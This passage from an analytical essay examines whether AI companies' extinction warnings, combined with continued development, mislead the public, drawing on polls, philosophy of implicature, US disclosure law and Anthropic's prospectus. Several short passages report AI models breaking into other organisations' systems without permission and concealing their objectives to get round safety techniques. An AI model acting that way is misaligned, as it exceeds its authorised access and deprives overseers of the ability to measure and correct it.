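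Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company soon said it would revise the draft. In his November essay Amodei wrote that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that the government should be able to block even the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In December he said that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Critics brought about at least part of this change. But the public learned what the company was asking for from a leak, and if influence over the rules is a reason to stay at the frontier, the public needs to know what the company asks for in private.

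## What the public and lawmakers concluded from the warnings

If the charge of tractability washing is right, people who hear a company warn of catastrophe and then see it keep building should be calmer than if they had heard only the warning. They might accept that the danger is real but assume that somebody has it under control. September 2026 was a good test of this, because the warnings suddenly reached a huge audience and pollsters asked about them within days.

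### Three statements in two days

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his argument was more specific. Coxon said the companies' safety work was no match for the pressure on them, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

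Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was doing all it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Stanciuc restates this as Anthropic not being on a path to finding a plan, which is bleaker than what Hubinger wrote, because a company that isn't clearly on track may still find one.

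On the same day, Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and its safety committee. According to Axios, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without "more robust alignment", he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" as a result. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He said this two months before he gave his 20 percent estimate in Toronto. He had long been worried, and Alexander cites an earlier remark in which he put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50-50.

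Christiano's appointment could reassure people or alarm them. Someone with his fears might join a company's board because he thinks the company can be made safe or because he thinks it badly needs watching, and his warning is compatible with either reason.

Coxon and Hubinger were less reassuring. Between them, they told the public that the people building AI believe it is dangerous, that Anthropic has no plan for the hardest part of the problem, and that researchers continue because of competitors. Anyone who accepted all of this had little reason to take continued building as a sign that the problem is under control.

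### How people and officials reacted

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so certainly fewer people read it. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Ball reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

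President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he also opposed a slowdown because he feared it would give China an advantage. On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House and held a press briefing with them, which Dario Amodei attended.

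None of these politicians reasoned quite as we would expect if the charge were true. A ban on superintelligence addresses whether anyone should build it at all, which is the question the companies are accused of keeping off the agenda. Trump's worry about China would be a reason to keep building whether or not the problem is tractable, and since he doesn't believe in the danger, its tractability is irrelevant to him.

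Van Hollen's statement comes closest. He would stop holding back AI development once rules were in place, and Congress could pass rules long before anyone knew how to align a superintelligence. But a testing regime might also show that nobody knows how, and he was asking for much more than the companies then had to do. Statements from three politicians are also weak evidence of what Congress as a whole believes.

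### Why old figures caused new alarm

Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation started a panic over claims people had been making for years. Amodei had given his 25 percent figure a year earlier, and the one-sentence statement on extinction was more than three years old.

Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is an obvious explanation for the alarm. If people had assumed that the companies had a solution, learning otherwise would probably have alarmed them. That would support the charge, because people would have been taking comfort from a solution they had only imagined.

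But the admission wasn't new either. OpenAI had told the public in July 2023 that it had no way to control a superintelligence, and Hubinger himself had called alignment unsolved in November 2025. Neither statement caused a comparable reaction, though both were more hopeful. OpenAI announced a team and a four-year goal at the same time, and Hubinger, writing for specialists, said Anthropic had a very good plan for the next stage.

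Some of the most prominent coverage focused on the odds of catastrophe. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives the odds but doesn't mention the lack of a plan. The *Newsnight* exchange that Ball describes was also about the odds. Someone who saw only that headline and exchange would have learned how worried Hubinger was, but not how little he thought Anthropic could do about superintelligence.

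Who gave the warnings probably mattered too. Coxon gave up a well-paid career to give his, and Hubinger was still a manager, whom most people would have expected to play the danger down. Both seemed to speak against their own interests, which makes a warning more credible.

Earlier events had also made the public more receptive to the warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Ball suggests that Coxon's post may have been the final straw.

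Axios compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. The odds would be frightening enough, but the admission is worse because passengers assume an aircraft maker has dealt with the known dangers before selling its aircraft. If people had assumed the same of AI companies, Hubinger's second sentence would come as a shock. The reaction alone doesn't show how much of it was due to that sentence.

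### Polls before and after

Surveys show that the public was already uneasy before September. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov poll from October 2025 in which a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of development. After the September statements, the polling firm Public First surveyed Americans for Politico, and The Express Tribune reported the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month, and in October Ortutay and Sanders reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre.

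| Source | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles, on Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Americans | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slowly |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
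| The Express Tribune, same poll | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
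| Ortutay and Sanders, on AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Changes in question wording could account for the whole rise from 53 percent in October 2025 to 63 and then 73 percent in September 2026, so the rise may not be an effect of the warnings. The later questions were easier to agree with. Someone can think that AI poses a moderate risk to humanity without thinking it likely to destroy humanity, and can be somewhat concerned about a threat they consider remote.

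The two questions about speed are more alike, and the share answering "too fast" was seven points lower in October than in May. Different organisations ran the polls, so this drop may also mean nothing. Still, there is little evidence that public opinion shifted as sharply as attention rose.

Comparisons are better when one pollster repeats a question. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent expected more good, little changed from March. But a fear of extinction doesn't necessarily affect what someone expects from AI in daily life.

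Much of the public's souring on AI came before Coxon resigned. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, before the resignation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI in March.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period, from 2023 to 2026. Over that time, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had seen the same companies give the same warnings and keep building, so the companies' conduct alone can't explain why their views diverged. Conservatives may have taken their cue from Trump, though these figures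 don't show that.

By September other polls also showed the split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. So even most Trump voters did not share his view that there was nothing to worry about.

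### Frightened, but of what?

These results contradict the simplest version of the charge, that the companies' conduct has lulled the public. Most Americans weren't calm about AI before or after September. They might have been even less calm if the companies had warned of extinction and stopped building, but no poll can measure that.

Critics could still be right about what people think should happen next. They say that continued building keeps people from asking whether anyone can solve the problem, and none of the questions in the table covers that. A person can be very worried and want AI to slow down, while assuming that engineers will solve the problem if they have enough time.

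Support for a slowdown fits that assumption well. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Another 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", which assumes that someone will be able to evaluate it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Politico poll, 48 percent backed a pause, but neither of its two main choices was to slow down.

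In an earlier survey, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asked Americans about AI as capable as a human expert. A majority thought that developers should never build it, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The institute described fewer than one in ten as "bought in". The institute has an interest in this result, and a question that mentions safety invites people to demand it. But people seem quite willing to ask for proof of tractability first when someone suggests it.

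The polls on trust are harder to reconcile with the charge, because people who distrust a company have less reason to infer from its conduct that it knows what it is doing. About three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Semafor reported that in Gallup's earlier survey only 27 percent had trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, so the distrust wasn't a reaction to Coxon.

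Critics could answer that the inference requires little trust. Passengers who think an airline is greedy still assume its pilots don't want to crash. People might likewise dislike Sam Altman or Amodei and still think neither would build something he expected to kill him.

About half the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least 24 percent of Americans think the leaders are sincere but have little or no trust in them, because the two shares add up to 124 percent. The charge is about people who believe the warning and trust the company to cope, and they can be no more than the 24 percent who have at least some trust in the leaders. That limit is rough, since it combines two polls and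 treats general trust in the leaders as trust in their ability to cope.

SmarterArticles also notes that people read about the danger and then go back to their chatbots. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One person who gives up a chatbot makes no measurable difference to the risk, so it is risky to infer from continued use that people doubt the danger or expect someone else to deal with it. The companies say much the same about their own effect on the risk, with less justification because each is so much larger than a single user. Inferring their beliefs from the fact that they keep building is also risky.

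People can also stop asking whether the problem is solvable without feeling reassured. Someone who hears that no company has a plan and that no company can stop may give up. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the 17 percent who think disaster is almost certain as fatalistic. Like reassurance, fatalism would let the companies carry on undisturbed, but they would have caused it by being too frightening, or too frank about the race.

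### What experiments on climate policy found

A poll can't separate the effect of the companies' warnings from the effect of their continued building, because everyone has been exposed to both. An experiment could, by telling randomly chosen groups different versions of the story. Climate researchers have run such experiments to test a similar worry, that people who hear about a technical fix for global warming will care less about cutting emissions.

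Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz published an experiment in 2016 with more than 650 people in Germany. They told some participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants did more to offset emissions than the rest, and the data suggested that the proposal itself had frightened them.

Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found a different pattern in a 2017 study of 984 American adults, who read about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about some of these methods, including machines that capture the gas directly, made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for policies to cut emissions. In some cases, other effects of the information partly offset this drop.

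So a possible fix can make people either more or less determined to deal with the cause, and much may depend on whether it sounds alarming or comforting. News that a company has nearly eliminated some kind of misbehaviour in its models might work like carbon removal and reassure people. Hubinger's admission would work more like the particles and alarm them, if it has either effect. The analogy is loose, because the climate researchers told people about a remedy, whereas AI companies are accused of leading people to infer one by continuing to build. But it suggests that announcements from the same company could have opposite effects.

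### The case that the warnings are the deception

Other critics think the companies mislead people by frightening them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth trillions need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. Customers may conclude that if AI can do that, it can also handle their email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real but thinks the warnings help sell AI even if nobody intends them to.

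Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks talk of extinction lets executives avoid answering for harm their products already do. She is not much interested in what they believe, but finds it suspicious that they raised the subject just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

A third accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over the rules. David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, similarly wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

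Ball objects more broadly that journalists hardly examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best. He also thinks the industry has persuaded people that technical progress is close to a law of nature. If he is right, that belief could do more than any reassurance to stop people asking whether the problem can be solved, since there is little point in asking if you think it can't be avoided.

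### Does Alexander's rebuttal work?

In October 2026 Alexander set out all three accusations and called them "clearly false". He replied that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first reply, he cites the survey of AI researchers already described, in which 72 percent also wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He adds Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. LeCun has raised plenty of money without appealing to fear, which counts against the view that fear is essential to selling AI.

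Outside experts have some ties to the industry. They go to the same conferences as people in the industry, and Hinton spent years at Google, so Ball could argue that they have absorbed its way of thinking. But if the companies had made up the danger to sell their products, their own staff would probably be much more alarmed than everyone else, and Alexander says they are not.

The New Yorker reports that in 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. In an early presentation, Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of AI labs, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money.

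The meeting was private, so Hedley can't have been performing for customers or voters, and Brockman evidently didn't see the proposal as a way to attract investment. The proposal also resembles what Amodei asked for in public nine years later. But the story depends on Hedley's memory. It is evidence only for Amodei's sincerity, and a cynic might say that Brockman's side won.

These two replies refute the idea that the companies invented the danger. They don't answer Serazio's or Lennard's argument, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product and draw news coverage away from other problems.

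Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. In the same month, nearly half of Americans said they wanted a pause. If the warnings were a sales campaign, it went badly, at least at first. But a few days of falling prices can't show how investors will value the companies in the long run, and investors may respond differently from the public.

The warnings don't seem to have distracted the public from other harms either. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also thought it highly important to limit environmental harm. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was still losing his job to self-driving trucks. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI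 to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. People seem able to worry about several things at once. This evidence isn't decisive, because worry about jobs might have grown even more without the talk of extinction.

Alexander's third reply is weakest against the accusation of regulatory capture, because it isn't dumb for a big company to ask for rules its rivals can't afford. The companies' lobbying record is a better answer. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have spared most small rivals. Their opposition would be strange if their warnings were a bid for regulation. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gives more support to the other half of Ahmed's accusation, that companies want to influence the rules, but critics of the bill complained that it was too weak, not too hard on competitors.

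The supposed strategy had not won over the government by September either. The president was dismissing the danger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. A company trying to capture its regulator would presumably rather write the standards itself.

### Opposite accusations

Serazio, Lennard and Ahmed think the companies make AI seem more dangerous, or its dangers more urgent, than the public has reason to believe, and they want people to be more sceptical of the warnings. Critics who allege tractability washing think the companies make AI seem too manageable, and they want people to take the warnings more seriously.

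They needn't be wholly opposed, because danger and manageability are different things and a company could exaggerate both. Capture would require this, because a company that tells lawmakers AI is too dangerous for all but a few trusted firms also has to persuade them that those firms can handle it. Serazio's sales pitch has a similar requirement, since few businesses would buy a system they expected to act against them. Only the distraction theory works equally well whether or not people think the danger is manageable.

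Some of the same evidence could therefore count in favour of both groups, and telling them apart takes more precise predictions.

| Accusation | What people would wrongly believe | Expected result if researchers tested audiences | Expected contents of private company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | AI is more powerful than it is | Warnings make people keener to buy AI or invest in it | Lower estimates of the danger than in public, if the exaggeration is deliberate |
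| Distraction | Extinction matters more than present harm | Warnings reduce concern about jobs, data centres and misuse | Decisions to issue warnings when other criticism grows, if the distraction is deliberate |
| Regulatory capture | Only a few large companies can be trusted with AI | Warnings raise support for rules that exclude smaller developers | Preference for rules that rivals would find hard to meet |
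| Tractability washing | The companies can manage the danger | News that the company is still building raises confidence that it can control AI | More doubt about a solution than in public, if the reassurance is deliberate |

Private records would mainly show what the companies intended. Hubinger's two posts provide a little evidence of this kind, because he wrote the first for his colleagues. Both are gloomier about superintelligence than Amodei's essays for the public. That difference fits the last row better than the first, but it could also reflect an honest disagreement between the two men.

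An experiment on audiences would test the charge better, since tractability washing requires no intent. Researchers could give two groups the same warning from the head of an AI company, tell only one group that the company is still building stronger systems, and ask both how likely it is that the company could keep such systems under control. Two more groups could read the warning, the fact that the company is still building, and one admission, either that it continues because of its rivals or that it has no plan. Their answers would show whether either admission cancels the effect. Detecting a difference of five percentage points reliably would take about 1,600 people per group, so the basic comparison would need a sample about one and a half times the size of Politico's.

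## When a true warning misleads: tests from philosophy and law

If such an experiment found that people grow more confident when they hear that a company is still building, the company could reply, often correctly, that it had said nothing false. But true statements can mislead, and American law prohibits some ways of misleading people with them.

### What one sentence implies

In lectures in 1967, the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, which means saying enough, having grounds for it, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark seems to fall short, they look for an unstated thought that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy post praises only the student's English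 and regular attendance. The professor must know more, and know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy. The professor could cancel the implicature, without contradiction, by adding that the student is also a brilliant philosopher.

Continued building is not an implicature on its own. Grice had earlier distinguished spots that mean measles from a bell that means the bus is full. The conductor rings the bell to tell people something, while the spots are only evidence of the disease. A company training a new model is closer to the spots. People may draw conclusions from the training, but the company isn't telling them anything until it speaks.

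Suppose a chief executive says, "There is a serious risk, and we are building this responsibly." Anthropic came close to saying this in September 2026, when it answered Jacob Coxon's resignation by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

When a company mentions a serious risk and then says it is building responsibly, a listener could assume that the second remark is relevant to the first because responsible building reduces the risk. The listener could also assume that a helpful speaker who knew of no way to reduce the risk enough would have said so, since that would be the most important thing to add. The listener could then conclude that the company's methods are probably adequate, or soon will be.

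On a weaker reading, the speaker means only that the company is doing what it can. Someone who had read Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence would probably read it that way. The stronger reading seems more natural for a general audience, largely because of the word "responsibly". People don't normally call it responsible to build something that might kill everyone without knowing how to prevent that.

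The speaker can cancel the stronger reading by saying, "There is a serious risk, we are building this responsibly, and we don't know whether anyone can make it safe." The statement is consistent, but "responsibly" now has to mean something like "more carefully than our competitors would". Dario Amodei's case for staying in the race requires only this comparative sense, but a worried listener wants to know whether the care is enough.

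A cancellation also works only for people who hear it. Hubinger's posts don't cancel the implication for a television viewer who hears only the chief executive's sentence.

### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Jennifer Saul examined the difference between lying and misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Roughly, to lie is to say something you believe is false while vouching for its truth, whether or not anyone believes it. To mislead is to leave someone with a false belief, which a speaker can do with true words and even by accident.

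Saul imagines a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy and cooks the dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether the food is safe, he can lie or say truthfully that he didn't put any peanuts in. Few people would think better of him for choosing the true sentence. Saul concludes that misleading is not, in general, morally better than lying, though she allows exceptions for settings such as courtrooms. If she is right, "everything we said was true" is a poor moral defence for a company that deliberately gave a false impression. A company that did so by accident is less to blame, but has still misled people.

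People are misled only if they end up with a false belief, so critics need to specify which belief they mean. One candidate is the belief that the company has good grounds for thinking it can control what it plans to build. Hubinger's admission suggests that this belief is false of Anthropic, at least for superintelligence. A charge about the company's evidence is therefore easier to prove than one about whether alignment is tractable, since nobody knows whether it is.

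Psychologists use the word "paltering" for deliberately misleading people with true statements. Todd Rogers, Richard Zeckhauser and three colleagues studied it in two pilot studies and six experiments in *Artful Paltering* (2017). In their example, a company's sales have grown for ten years, but it expects them to be flat next year. When asked about next year, its negotiator replies that sales have grown consistently for a decade.

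The experiments compared paltering with telling the truth and with lying outright, mostly in negotiations where one side knew something the other would have wanted to know. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better terms than those who told the truth, but they also risked ending with no deal and a damaged reputation. In judging the same statements, palterers focused on whether they were true, while the people they had misled focused on the impression they gave. People judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when it was unprompted.

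Some caution about the results is warranted because one of the five authors was Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after concluding that she had committed misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Still, the pattern closely resembles the dispute between Rob Bensinger and Anthropic's defenders. Both sides could be reporting the facts accurately, since the defenders point to the 25 percent that Amodei stated and Bensinger points to the overall impression.

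Paltering involves an attempt to mislead, and many of Anthropic's critics concede that its people mostly aren't trying to deceive anyone. On that view, Anthropic hasn't paltered, even if it has misled the public.

### What American law prohibits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, deception requires "a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer". The commission considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the company. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does with a product. The commission doesn't have to prove intent. It looks at the overall impression, so a correction in small print may not rescue a misleading headline, much as a cancellation works only for those who hear it.

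The test fits the charge of tractability washing in every respect except materiality. Someone who pays for a chatbot is buying today's model, and City AM reports that Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that superintelligence worried him. A customer who is wrong about whether anyone can control a future superintelligence may still have received the product they paid for. When Amodei writes a policy essay or testifies to senators, he isn't advertising a product, so the First Amendment protects his speech much more strongly than it protects advertising.

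The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which protects investors, forbids false statements of material fact and leaving out "a material fact necessary in order to make the statements made … not misleading". In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the part about omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence. It compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and pure silence to a child not telling them about the cake at all. The first child misleads by implicature. A company that says nothing about whether alignment is solvable is like the second child, and breaks this part of the rule only if its silence makes something else it said misleading.

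A speaker is liable under Rule 10b-5 only if they meant to mislead or were reckless. Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter. Buyers can sue a company over a material error or omission in the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public, even if it was an honest mistake.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the charge. It forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so sincere optimism isn't enough if no reasonable developer would have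 shared it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, including a model evading its developer's control. That definition covers disasters far smaller than extinction. But the first part of the ban is about a developer's own frontier models, and it is unclear whether it covers remarks about superintelligence in general or about a system nobody has built.

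New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. This was narrower than California's clause because it would have covered an interview only if the speaker was discussing one of those documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended clause appears to follow California's wording.

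| Law | Whom it protects | Must the speaker know the statement misleads? | Usual consequence | Known case about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Consumers | No | An order to stop, with fines for disobeying it | None |
| Rule 10b-5 | People who buy or sell securities | Yes, or be reckless | Damages to investors; penalties sought by the SEC | None |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of newly registered shares | No, when they sue the company itself | Damages for the fall in the shares' value | None |
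| California's SB 53 | The public, through the state attorney general | No, but a reasonable statement in good faith is exempt | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, through the state attorney general | Apparently as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it, and the state seems not to have sued. It is easier to check whether OpenAI followed its framework than whether its outlook was too optimistic.

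The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that his agency too was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Reuters didn't name any company. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle SEC charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their own use of AI. That was AI washing, a much simpler offence because investigators could find out what software the firms used.

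### What Anthropic told investors

A company has the strongest legal reason to be careful in its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors. In September 2026, soon after Hubinger's post, the online publication The State of AI argued that talk of existential risk had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic. The company would soon have to describe the same risks in a document that its officers and directors signed.

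Anthropic made that document public on 26 October. In it, the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Because the models increasingly do Anthropic's research, including its safety research, misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

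Anthropic also said that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. It disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. This disclosure was prudent because courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened.

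These admissions are remarkable for a company selling shares, and more specific than most of what Amodei told the public in his essays. An investor who read them would have little reason to think that Anthropic had alignment under control. But the passages reporters quoted do not go as far as Hubinger, who admitted that there was no plan yet for superintelligence. Saying that safety measures may fall behind suggests that they are keeping up now.

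The extinction warning is milder than the bare quotation suggests. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that it concerns advanced systems that people develop and operate without enough safeguards and oversight. For comparison, if a parent says, "If you don't do your homework, you can't go out," the child will assume that doing the homework is enough. In the same way, this warning carries the implicature that some amount of safeguards would be enough, which may not be true of superintelligence.

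Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He adds that the business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Amodei's essays warn about using AI to improve AI.

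In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects instead that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is mostly because securities law requires companies to disclose what could hurt their shareholders. Anthropic therefore follows its account of AI models acting harmfully on their own by noting that a serious incident could "adversely affect our business". Someone who doesn't own shares runs the same risk of dying but has no comparable right to a full account of it.

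The length of a company's warnings is weak evidence of how worried it is. Mills found that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But risk factors also protect the company, since an investor can hardly complain of a danger that the prospectus described. A company can get into serious trouble for understating a risk but almost none for overstating one. A frightening passage is therefore weaker evidence of what executives believe than it looks, and a reassuring one is stronger. The safety passage that Ortutay quotes is cautious. Anthropic says that frontier developers have to invest in safety and alignment to help the technology spread responsibly, but it doesn't promise that the investment will work.

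Anthropic seeks business customers partly by stressing how seriously it takes safety. A customer who heard in September about the "strongest safeguards" and an investor who read in October that alignment may become harder to measure got very different impressions from the same company. Yet both statements can be true, because the strongest safeguards in an industry may still be too weak. "Strongest" compares Anthropic with other companies, as "responsibly" does when a speaker has cancelled its usual implication.

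### The other companies' filings

xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026, and SpaceX has also filed a prospectus. It warned investors that investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products might cost it access to some markets, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April. A group of nonprofits wrote a letter about xAI's safety practices before the share sale. One of its authors, Page Hedley, the lawyer who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, told WIRED that those practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". Another complaint, from SOC Investment Group, accused SpaceX of omissions about xAI, but these concerned staff departures and whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

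The introduction to the risk factors in SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, shows how lawyers prepare for accusations of half-truth. SpaceX describes its disclosures as "our beliefs and opinions" and says that the past events it mentions are only examples, which don't indicate whether other risks have already occurred. In Grice's terms, SpaceX is trying to cancel an implicature before anyone draws it. A court doesn't have to treat such a general disclaimer as effective.

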